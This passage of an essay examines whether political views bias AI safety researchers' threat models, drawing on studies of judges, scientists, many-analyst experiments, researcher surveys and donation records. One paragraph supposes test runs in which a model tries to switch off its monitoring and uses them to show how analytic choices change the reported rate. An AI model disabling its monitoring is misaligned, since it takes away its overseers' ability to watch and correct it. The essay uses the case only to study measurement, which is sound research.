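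The judges had political views too, and were divided along the same lines as the public on the dangers of climate change and on legalizing marijuana. Legal training and practice seem to have protected them from political bias, but only when they were doing legal work. The study used only two written problems, so it can't rule out a small bias, or a larger one in real cases where judges care about the outcome. Still, the finding gives some reason to expect that an AI safety researcher with strong political views could keep them out of a familiar technical task, though less reason to expect this when the researcher predicts how Congress or a rival company will behave.

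Scientists who assess risks have a worse record, although the evidence about them comes from surveys and is harder to interpret. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government. Toxicologists also disagreed about whether a chemical's effects on animals predict its effects on people, an inference that much of their field depends on. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found similar divisions in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities or in state and local government saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private laboratories. This was true whatever their field, although life scientists also saw more risk than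 physicists, chemists and engineers.

An employer's interests could have biased these scientists, just as having a side in a lawsuit biased participants in the bargaining experiment. Alternatively, people who think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company, or scientists in industry may work with different substances or know more about the precautions companies take. We can't tell from this whose estimates were closer to the truth. Universities have their own pressures, so it would be wrong to treat academic toxicologists as the unbiased standard. The surveys do show that the views of scientists with relevant training can differ according to where they work, and AI safety researchers also work in different places, including companies, universities, governments and nonprofits.

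*Of Risks and Regulations* (2009), by Corley, Scheufele and Hu, examines politics more directly. The researchers surveyed leading American nanotechnology scientists, at a time when little was known about the technology's risks, to find what predicted support for regulating it. Scientists who saw greater risks supported more regulation, while the benefits they saw made no significant difference. Economically conservative scientists tended to support regulation less, even after the researchers controlled for how much risk each scientist saw. That need not involve any distortion, since scientists who agree on a risk may value economic freedom differently. The distortion that matters most for threat models is political influence on perceptions of risk, and this comparison could not detect it because it held those perceptions fixed.

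Experiments on peer review come closer to testing for distortion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In a 1975 experiment, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. One version reported that the activists had higher wellbeing than other students, and the other reported that they had lower wellbeing. Left-leaning reviewers rated the first version significantly higher. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers evaluated an invented study of relations between a majority and minorities, and rated the same research design higher when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. In both experiments, experts' ratings depended on the study's conclusion, but the objection about prior beliefs applies here too.

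Economists seem to be influenced by who makes a claim. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each statement without telling them. Economists agreed less when the statement was attributed to someone outside the profession's mainstream than when it was attributed to someone within it. They also agreed less when it had no name attached, which suggests that part of the effect was deference to famous people. Yet 82% said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

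Javdani and Chang interpret this as ideological bias, which may be too strong. An economist with a good track record is more likely to be right, so a name can be evidence, particularly about a complicated claim that no one can check on the spot. But most participants thought that names should not affect their judgement, so they made a mistake by their own standard when names did affect it. Similarly, a warning about AI may be more or less convincing depending on whether Anthropic, Meta or an academic critic of both issued it.

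*Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2022) found that a program could accurately predict economists' observed political behaviour from the phrases in their academic articles, even for economists who were not in its training data. Liberal and conservative economists also tended to work in different fields, which makes the cause hard to identify. An economist who studies inequality will use different words from one who studies taxation, and may have chosen the subject for political reasons without distorting any results.

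### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The ideal test would give researchers with different politics the same data and the same question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, though their aim was to measure how much scientists' results vary when they analyze the same data. They recruited 73 teams, mostly of sociologists and political scientists, to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions, health care and public housing. The data came from a large international survey of political attitudes and covered 31 countries.

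Each team first reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect, then designed its own test. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so there was no reward for a striking result. The 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and about 17% were significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' expertise, beliefs and attitudes to immigration did not explain why the results differed.

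Four years later, Breznau changed his mind. He and the economist George Borjas reanalysed the data and argued that ideology had mattered. Before the teams began their analysis, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and in nearly every other case called it anti-immigration if even one member answered 1 or 2. They needed this loose definition of anti-immigration because only 7.7% of the researchers answered 1 or 2, and nobody answered 0.

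| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates that were strongly negative and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Average score from referees | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social policies, and Borjas and Breznau assumed that pro-immigration researchers would welcome this finding. The average estimates for the groups of teams are in the expected order but differ little. The gap grew when they adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, with pro-immigration teams' estimates 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031). That difference is large compared with the spread of the results, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

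#### How politics might have got in

None of the teams had to falsify anything, because the task left them many choices. Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to combinations of five:

- whether to merge attitudes to health care, housing and so on into a single score;
- whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants a country has or by how many arrive each year;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble one another;
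- whether to include all the available countries;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

A competent researcher could defend either answer to each of these, and no single choice mattered much. But the teams used 58 combinations, and some gave much lower estimates than others. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate of all the models that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The combinations that pro-immigration teams chose had averages 0.058 higher than those that anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the total gap of 0.085. With another measure of ideology, the five choices accounted for 54%.

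These percentages probably overstate how much the choices explain. If only one team used a certain combination, the average for that combination is that team's own result. Any other reason for the team's unusual estimate, including chance, then gets counted as an effect of the five choices. This is most likely at the two extremes, where the ideological teams stood out.

Borjas and Breznau suggest that the pattern could have arisen innocently. Analysis takes time, and researchers tend to stop when they get a result that makes sense to them. They might try another model if an unwelcome result makes less sense, but write up a welcome one, without realising that they are holding the two to different standards. The organisers did not record which models the teams tried and abandoned, so nobody knows whether this happened.

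Other participants in the experiment acted as referees, scoring each team's methods without seeing its results. The moderate teams got the best scores. The pro-immigration teams got the worst, even though they had the strongest statistical backgrounds. Ideology may have led teams to poorer methods, or the referees may have preferred conventional ones. Borjas and Breznau concede that an unconventional method may have been nearer the truth.

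The data also bear on the objection about prior beliefs. The organisers had asked the researchers both whether immigration reduces support for social policies and what they thought of immigration laws. *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports a correlation of only −0.08 between the two answers. Taking beliefs into account barely changed the effect of ideology, and beliefs did not themselves predict the average estimate. If the effect is real, it looks more like distortion than an honest difference in expectations. However, the measure of belief was too crude to pick up finer differences, since about 92% of the researchers answered either that immigration somewhat reduces support or that it has no effect.

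#### What the critics found

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, checked Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis with one of their own and think ideology had no robust effect. They mainly criticise the adjustment for academic discipline. Without any adjustments, ideology had no significant effect on the average estimate, as the supplementary materials also show. The effect became significant only when Borjas and Breznau compared teams from similar disciplines.

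An adjustment like this sometimes reveals a real effect. If disciplines that favour immigration also teach methods that give low estimates, the two influences cancel out, and comparing researchers within a discipline will separate them. Statisticians call this suppression. It can also mean that someone chose the wrong adjustments, and Lenz and Sahn (2020), in *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and Without Transparency*, examine how often published findings depend on suppression without readers being told. Borjas and Breznau disclose that their result depends on adjusting for discipline, and reason that disciplines train people in different methods and may also shape their politics. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this does not explain why the disciplines should have hidden an effect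 of ideology.

The way Borjas and Breznau sorted the disciplines also put some teams in categories of their own, because no other team had the same mixture of disciplines. A team with no others in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. Auspurg and Brüderl found four such teams, with 80 estimates between them, whose results went against the ideological pattern. When they changed the categories to bring these teams back in, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they constructed the outcome measure and weighted the teams as Breznau and colleagues had in 2022.

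Auspurg and Brüderl call the treatment of the four teams a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call that claim false and say nothing in the critique warrants a correction. Either way, a result that depends on how four of the 71 teams are categorised is fragile.

Both sides tried to settle the dispute by running many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found one in only three, the original analysis and two close variants. These totals are weaker evidence than they look, because all the versions use the same 71 teams and so are not independent tests, and because each side decided which versions were reasonable enough to count. The dispute has itself become an example of the problem, since two groups of competent researchers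 drew opposite conclusions from one dataset through defensible choices.

Gelman (2026), in *The new rule in economics*, notes that Borjas and Breznau counted results as significant at the 10% level, and that their reply put a star even on results at the 20% level. The usual standard in many fields is 5%, although 10% is common in economics. Gelman, a statistician, thinks the data are noisy and that it would be better to admit this. But he also rejects the idea that an effect is zero because it misses a threshold. That caution also applies to the critics, Auspurg and Brüderl. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a real bias of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance, so they have not shown that the researchers were unbiased.

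There are also doubts about what the experiment measured. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for health care, in which case two teams could report different numbers and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the usual situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defence of the original study, but it makes a politically convenient choice harder to interpret as an error, since a researcher's politics might influence which question they find interesting.

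It is unclear which result each side wanted. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* observes that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. They would welcome a finding that it does. If the pro-immigration teams included both libertarians and social democrats, their biases could have cancelled out, and a single question about immigration laws would not have revealed this.

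The experiment leaves little doubt that skilled researchers can get very different results from the same data, but it offers only weak evidence that their politics pushed the results in a particular direction. Even if ideology had an effect, it explained little of the variation. The adjusted analysis of the estimates, which included ideology, discipline, experience and team size, accounted for about 7% of it.

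### How far AI risk resembles these fields

Research on AI risk has the two features that made the immigration results so scattered. Data are scarce, particularly about catastrophes that have not happened, and researchers have many defensible ways to analyse them. Suppose a team runs 200 tests on a model, and in 12 of them the model tries to switch off its monitoring. In half of the tests, the team told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, and 10 of the 12 attempts came from that half. A researcher who counts every test gets a rate of 6%. One who excludes the tests with extreme instructions, because ordinary users rarely write them, gets 2 out of 100, or 2%. If only one of those two attempts would have worked, a researcher who counts only successful attempts in the same 100 tests gets 1%.

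A researcher could honestly give any of the three figures, because each answers a slightly different question. One who wants stricter rules may find the first more natural, and one who dislikes them may prefer the last, without either noticing a political reason for the choice. Most steps in a threat model require a choice like this. If someone's choices lean the same way at five steps and each changes the probability by a factor of 1.5, the final figure changes by a factor of more than seven. AI risk researchers also have more freedom than the immigration teams did, because they aren't given a common dataset. They decide which experiments to run, which past technologies to compare AI with, and what counts as a catastrophe.

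*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review covering several disciplines, warns that small datasets combined with many possible analyses produce surprising results that later studies often fail to reproduce. It adds that opponents of climate policy have for years used contradictory findings to suggest that scientists know nothing reliable. The same could happen to estimates of AI risk, even if no one's politics had influenced them.

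In the surveys, toxicologists disagreed about whether harm to animals predicts harm to people, much as AI researchers disagree about whether a model's behaviour in an artificial test predicts what it will do in ordinary use. When experts haven't settled how much weight to give their main kind of evidence, a wide range of likelihood ratios can seem reasonable, and their wishes or their employers' interests can more easily influence which one they use. Borjas and Breznau add that research on a policy tends to attract people who care about that policy. This is surely true of AI safety, where many people chose the work because they were already worried and others took up the subject to argue against regulation.

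In other respects AI researchers are better placed, because much of their technical work gets quick feedback. For example, a claim that a safeguard stops an attack is disproved when someone gets past the safeguard. Where a task has shared methods and frequent correction, AI researchers may be more like the judges, whose politics did not affect their legal work. Forecasts of how governments and companies will act over decades have neither shared methods nor frequent correction.

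AI safety researchers' motives may also be less clearly political than those in most of the experiments. Americans know which answer on gun control suits their party, and in Thaler's experiment stronger partisans were more biased. Views on AI don't divide so neatly by party, so political motives could be weaker among the researchers than among Thaler's participants, or could bias people with the same politics in different directions. Loyalty to an employer or to one side of the argument about AI may matter more. A study that recorded only whether researchers were on the left or the right would miss these loyalties.

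## The political make-up of AI safety research and who selects into it

Only one survey seems to have asked alignment researchers directly about their politics. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, posted invitations to it on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 125 alignment researchers completed one questionnaire, and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment completed another. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, Berg (2024) reports that about 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative.

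The remaining researchers, about 40%, were neither. They gave a wide range of answers, including many unusual labels of their own that AE Studio grouped under "Other". So the survey suggests that the field has almost no conservatives but is not uniformly left-wing.

AE Studio also measured moral values on three scales: traditionalism (respect for authority, loyalty and established customs), compassion (fairness and care for the vulnerable) and liberty (resistance to government control and support for a right to personal wealth). Both the researchers and the effective altruists scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Most people in both groups were near the middle on liberty, but the researchers leaned slightly towards it and the effective altruists slightly away from it, a statistically significant difference.

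The liberty scores are weak evidence against the suspicion that people enter AI safety because they already want a stronger state. But more than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The question did not specify who would enforce a pause, and Berg suggests asking researchers how they would react if a government enforced it.

### Whom the survey missed

Even if the 125 researchers had been a random sample, finding four conservatives would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 8%. But they were volunteers who had seen a forum post and chosen to spend about 15 minutes on a long list of psychological questions. One person who quit partway through commented that the survey probably attracted junior people who placed a low value on their time.

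AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This reply is good evidence that the respondents were not amateurs, but weaker evidence that they were representative, because AE Studio listed an employer even if only one of its employees took part.

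The survey was also for technical researchers, so it left out people who study AI policy, although the steps of a threat model that involve companies and states are largely their subject. Researchers who don't read the two forums were unlikely to hear of it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which describes a different survey, lists groups concerned with existential risk outside the main cluster around effective altruism, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and people around Anthropic. Nobody knows whether the people AE Studio missed are to the left or right of those who answered.

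The results are also more than two years old and date from before AI became an issue in American elections. No newer survey of safety researchers' politics seems to have replaced them.

### Neighbouring communities

Larger surveys cover the communities that many people in AI safety come from. These surveys use different categories, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| Group | Number who took part | On the left | Libertarian | On the right |
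|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio, 2024) | about 125 | 55% progressive | no figure given | 3% conservative |
| Effective altruists (AE Studio, 2024) | about 250 | 80% progressive | no figure given | 1% conservative |
| Effective altruists (the movement's own survey, 2024) | 2,078 | 70% | 7% | 4.5% |
| LessWrong users (2024 census) | 279 | 54% liberal or social democrat | 27.5% | 5% conservative |
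| Astral Codex Ten readers (2025) | 5,975 | 65% Democratic | included in "other" (22%) | 10% Republican |

Conservatives are scarce in all of them. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten with American adults, of whom 28% were Democrats, 26% Republicans and 44% independents in 2024. The author warns that an AI wrote much of the analysis code, but a coding error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 7.4% of readers had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier.

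Libertarians are common on LessWrong but fairly rare among effective altruists. Their share in a survey also depends on where it recruits respondents. Among Astral Codex Ten readers who identified as effective altruists in 2024, about 15% were libertarians, twice the figure in the movement's own survey. Differences in question wording may explain part of this gap, but people who reach effective altruism through a blog popular with libertarians probably differ from those who reach it through a student group. AE Studio recruited alignment researchers for its survey on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and their politics could also differ by where they were recruited.

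These figures describe readers, most of whom are not researchers. Only 41 people in the LessWrong census, about 15%, said they worked in or studied AI, and not all of them would have worked on safety. About a third of Astral Codex Ten readers were not very worried, or not worried at all, about existential risk from AI. The surveys also share respondents, so they do not provide independent confirmation of one another. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 88 of the 186 people who took that year's LessWrong census had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. (LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of such polls, includes an announcement of a newer census in December 2025 but no results from it.)

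Outsiders who judge these communities by what they read online may get the politics wrong, because a few prolific commenters can make a community seem to hold views that most of its members don't. Astral Codex Ten notes that its comment section seems full of people demanding harsher punishment for criminals, but 86% of readers surveyed wanted no jail time for someone caught shoplifting for the first time.

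### What staff donations add

Political donations are public in the United States, so they avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey, but they have their own selection problem because few people donate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. Much of the money went to candidates who favoured stricter rules on AI than their opponents did, such as Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, both Democrats.

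The total later grew to $5.29 million, according to *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's tracker of spending on AI politics. Six contributions to Public First, the pro-regulation network, made up $3.15 million of it and seem to have helped mainly Democrats. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First's super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to an affiliate called Jobs and Democracy PAC. That affiliate backs Democrats, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A few Anthropic employees also gave to a sister committee, Defending Our Values PAC.

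AI company employees sometimes differ politically from their employers. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes a split between some OpenAI employees and the company's president, Greg Brockman, a funder of Leading the Future. The Mission Local article counts 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000, and two who gave $205,000 to a committee that supported him against Leading the Future. Google employees gave about $274,000 by Transformer's count, and their top two recipients were Wiener and Bores.

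These donations are weak evidence that AI company staff are on the left. The tracker covers only political spending related to AI, so it leaves out whatever else the donors support. Bores was running in a Democratic primary, but a conservative who cared only about AI safety might also have given to him. The records also identify donors by employer, so they don't distinguish a company's safety researchers from its lawyers and sales staff.

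Donations can be strategic too. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. His few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and Shultz points out that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. The donations alone can't show whether Brown is a sincere conservative.

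AI safety is not the only field with few conservatives. Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* found that 15% of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in a midterm campaign, apparently that of 2022, a higher share than in the previous two elections. These donors were not all engineers, and the figure measures the share of money, not of people. Still, anyone hiring from large technology companies for any job would expect to find few conservatives. Comparing safety researchers with the whole American public therefore exaggerates how much of their political lean has to do with AI safety.

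### How a field becomes lopsided

A field can have few conservatives because of where it recruits, who wants to join or who leaves. These are selection effects, which change the make-up of the group without changing anyone's views.

Recruitment can affect the field's political make-up if organisations look for people where conservatives are already rare. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. A programme that advertises at such universities and on LessWrong will get few conservative applicants even if it treats every applicant fairly.

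Self-selection may also play a part. People who value tradition may be less drawn to a field that worries about machines nobody has yet built, and may expect to feel out of place among its members. The low traditionalism scores in AE Studio's survey fit this explanation, but they fit the other explanations equally well, because a survey of current members doesn't show how the field came to have those members.

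Right-leaning members may also be more likely to leave effective altruism. Some individuals' answers to the effective altruism survey in 2022 can be matched with their answers in 2024. Of the 79 people who were on the right or centre right in 2022, 85% did not reappear in 2024, compared with 77% of those on the left and 73% of those on the centre left. But 79 is a small number, and some of those who did not reappear may have just skipped the survey or used a different email address.

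The proportion of effective altruists who placed themselves on the left fell between 2022 and 2024, and the same records suggest that much of the fall came from people changing their minds. Of the 228 people on the left whom the organisers could follow, 61 had moved to the centre left. One reader suggested a selection effect, in which many had quit over the movement's scandals, but people on the left were only slightly more likely to drop out of the records than those in the centre.

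Separating the effects of recruitment, self-selection and exit would require comparing people at each stage. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has done part of this for gender. In a comment on Berg's post, its representative reported 4.6 men for every woman among applicants in winter 2023–24, and 4 for every woman among the scholars on the programme. The imbalance was therefore present before MATS chose anyone. If MATS and similar programmes also asked applicants about their politics, and asked them again a few years later, they could find out at which stage conservatives become underrepresented.

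### What a lopsided field could overlook

A shortage of one political outlook could make a field's threat models worse even if every member reasons well. Suppose researchers have identified four separate ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and have correctly given them a combined probability of 4%. If they have all missed a fifth with a probability of 2%, their total is a third too low. Checking each researcher for bias would not reveal the problem, because no one has misjudged any evidence.

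People tend to think first of the harms they already fear. A religious conservative might ask what happens to families and congregations when children confide mainly in AI companions, or whether an agency created to stop dangerous models would later police political speech. Progressives and libertarians can think of these harms too, but may think of them later or give them less attention. If about 3% of researchers are conservative, a randomly chosen group of ten has a nearly three-in-four chance of including no conservatives.

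Missing objections can push an estimate in either direction. If everyone reviewing a threat model distrusts companies, nobody may challenge a 90% probability that competition will force a release. If they all distrust regulators, the model's estimate of the chance that a regulator steps in may be too low. AI safety probably includes people with each kind of distrust, given the spread of researchers' liberty scores and the number of libertarians on LessWrong. Objections that depend on traditional values are more likely to be missing.

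AE Studio's survey offers some indirect evidence that objections go unspoken. Most of the alignment researchers it surveyed in 2024 did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, within five years, but they wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety work as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, when most did not. People who believe they are in a minority have a reason to keep quiet, even when most of their colleagues privately agree. In written answers, some respondents described the field as small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. None of this was about party politics, although Berg warns that the lack of conservatives could cause problems like those in academia, particularly as both communities become more involved in policy.

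This is still an argument about what could happen. Researchers can study harms they don't personally fear and ask outsiders to criticise their work. A fairly easy way to test whether the shortage matters would be to ask politically different groups with similar technical knowledge to list ways AI could cause serious harm, then check which items appear on only one group's list.

### A correlation that comes from who joins

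Selection can also make politics and risk estimates look connected when they are not. This is called collider bias, a correlation that appears only because both traits affect who is included. Suppose a campaign for AI regulation invites 400 people to join, with 100 in each combination of libertarian or not and high or low estimate of AI risk. All the non-libertarians with high estimates join. So do half the non-libertarians with low estimates, because they like regulation anyway, and half the libertarians with high estimates, because their concern about the danger outweighs their dislike of regulation. None of the libertarians with low estimates join.

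| | Everyone | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-libertarian, high estimate | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Non-libertarian, low estimate | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Libertarian, high estimate | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Libertarian, low estimate | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Among all 400 people, half the libertarians and half the non-libertarians have high estimates, so the traits are unrelated. Among the campaign's members, all 50 libertarians have high estimates, compared with 100 of the 150 others. Someone who surveyed only members might conclude that libertarian beliefs make people more afraid of AI. A survey of only non-members could lead to the same mistake, because a third of the libertarians in that group have high estimates and none of the others do.

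In a LessWrong exchange about why some libertarians favour regulating AI, the original poster, who was one of them, observed that libertarians who called for regulation tended to be more pessimistic about AI than other people who called for it. A commenter replied that this pattern would appear even if libertarianism and pessimism were unrelated in the general population, since a libertarian needs a stronger reason to ask for government help. The poster's impression may well have been accurate, but it was based on people who already supported regulation, so it reveals little about libertarians in general.

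A career in AI safety could work the same way as the campaign. A progressive with friends in the field might join while only moderately worried, whereas a conservative who expected to feel out of place might join only if very worried. The field's few conservatives would then have higher risk estimates than its progressives, even though politics had not influenced anyone's estimate. Selection could also hide a real connection between politics and worry about AI. If progressives in the wider population were more worried than conservatives, the difference in who joins could cancel that gap among researchers, and a survey of the field would show no gap.

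Selection bias affects any study that looks only at people already in the field, including AE Studio's finding that liberty scores helped predict which researchers supported a pause. Adding more researchers to the sample would not help, because they would have been selected in the same way. A better study would also include people with similar technical training who considered working on AI safety and chose something else.

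## Whether ideology predicts AI researchers' views of risk

AI safety researchers chose a field concerned with danger, so AI researchers in general are a better group to study for a link between politics and views of risk. Two surveys of this wider group and one of alignment researchers measured both political outlook and opinions about AI. None of the three included a question about how likely a catastrophe was, so they provide only limited evidence about threat models.

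### Perceived risks among AI scientists

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed people at American institutions who had published papers on AI. Bao emailed 29,655 of them in March and April 2022, and 2,352 (8%) responded. Bao excluded people in the arts and humanities and people who said their work was unrelated to AI, which left 2,199 for analysis. On scales from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative), these scientists averaged 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social ones, which is left of centre, but their views varied enough for a comparison by ideology.

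Participants rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The four risks in the analysis were that AI would worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. The four benefits were a stronger economy, greater national security, better health and help against terrorism. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

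| Group | Share of scientists | Perceived risks | Perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | High | High |
| Supportive | 23% | Low to medium | High |
| Sceptical | 21% | High | Low to medium |
| Ambiguous | 9% | Medium | Medium |
| Indifferent | 6% | Low | Low to medium |

The sizes of some groups depend heavily on the method. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 article by Bao, Calice and Brossard that has the same number of respondents but puts only 9.5% of the scientists in the sceptical group and 28.8% in the ambiguous group. The ambivalent group is almost the same size in both, at 40.9% in the 2025 article.

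Liberal scientists were more likely than conservative ones to be sceptical rather than ambivalent. Each step towards conservatism multiplied the odds of being sceptical by 0.75 on economic issues and by 0.72 on social issues. But the sceptical and ambivalent groups saw similarly high risks and differed in how much benefit they expected. The supportive and ambivalent groups differed in the risks they saw, but ideology did not significantly predict which of these two groups a scientist was in once Bao had controlled for other factors. In these comparisons, politics was more clearly connected with the benefits scientists expected from AI than with the risks they saw.

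Bao also scored perceived risks and perceived benefits separately, and found a small link between ideology and each. The table gives standardized coefficients. A coefficient of −0.11 means that scientists who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more conservative rated the risks 0.11 standard deviations lower, with the other factors held constant.

| Characteristic | Perceived risks | Perceived benefits |
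|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Social conservatism | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Belief that scientists know best what is good for the public | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Belief that science is the best source of knowledge | not significant | 0.22 |
| Attention to political news | 0.16 | not significant |
| Being male | not significant | 0.08 |
| Age | −0.09 | not significant |

Bao's figures imply that a scientist two steps more conservative than another on both scales would rate the risks about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point scale. Two steps is roughly the distance between a moderate liberal and a moderate conservative. All the factors in the analysis together explained about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. Ideology and the two beliefs about science accounted for 4.6 percentage points of that, so ideology alone explained less than 5% of the variation.

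Attention to political news was more strongly associated with perceived risk than either kind of ideology was. Scientists who follow politics may read more about harms from AI, or those who already worry about them may pay more attention to politics.

Bao asked how likely each harm was, not how bad it would be, so people who differed only in their values should have given the same answers. But all four risks depend largely on how companies, employers and governments use AI, and political priors are relevant to predicting that. Someone who expects firms to replace workers whenever it is profitable has a reason to think job losses likely. The correlation is therefore as consistent with an honest difference in starting assumptions as with distortion. A technical question would have been a better test for distortion, but the survey didn't include one.

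The choice of risks may even have determined which side looked more worried. Inequality and job losses are familiar concerns of the left. If the list had included government censorship or a hostile country overtaking the United States, conservatives might have rated the risks higher than liberals did. We can also learn little about libertarians from the results, because Bao measured economic and social views separately and did not test whether combining conservative economic views with liberal social ones has an effect of its own. Bao collected the answers before the release of ChatGPT, so many of these scientists may have changed their minds since.

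### Forecasts about conscious machines

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when AI systems would have subjective experience, which means perceiving and feeling things from a first-person point of view. American parties have no obvious position on this question. The median estimates were a 1% chance that such a system already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

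Researchers' self-reported position on a left–right scale did not significantly predict these forecasts, but it did predict some of their value judgements, such as how far to protect businesses or the welfare of AI systems. One would expect this pattern if politics influenced researchers' values but not their forecasts about AI.

However, these forecasts are not estimates of risk, since someone who expects conscious machines by 2050 may fear them or look forward to them. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 46% of the researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 25% disagreed.

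The survey could also have missed a weak link between politics and the forecasts. About 500 researchers finished it, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.12. If the true correlation were only 0.07, the size of Bao's coefficient for economic conservatism and perceived risk, the chance would be about one in three.

The findings about values are also uncertain because they come from exploratory regressions that tested several characteristics against many answers, with no correction for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Among 40 tests of effects that do not exist, about two will look significant by chance. Correction can change whether a result is significant. In a separate analysis, Dreksler and colleagues tested whether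 researchers' average support for protecting the welfare of conscious AI systems differed from neutral. The p-value was 0.006 before correction and 0.072 afterwards, so the result was no longer significant.

Political ideology can only help predict researchers' answers to questions on which they disagree. Nearly all the researchers wanted to protect the welfare of humans, so there was almost no disagreement for ideology to explain. They were divided over whether to protect the welfare of corporations and conscious AI systems, so ideology could help predict their answers to those questions.

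### What a survey with four conservatives could detect

AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers is the only one of the three that covers people who work on AI safety. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that AE Studio tried to predict the researchers' opinions from their scores for personality and moral values, using a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The liberty score was the most useful for predicting who supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

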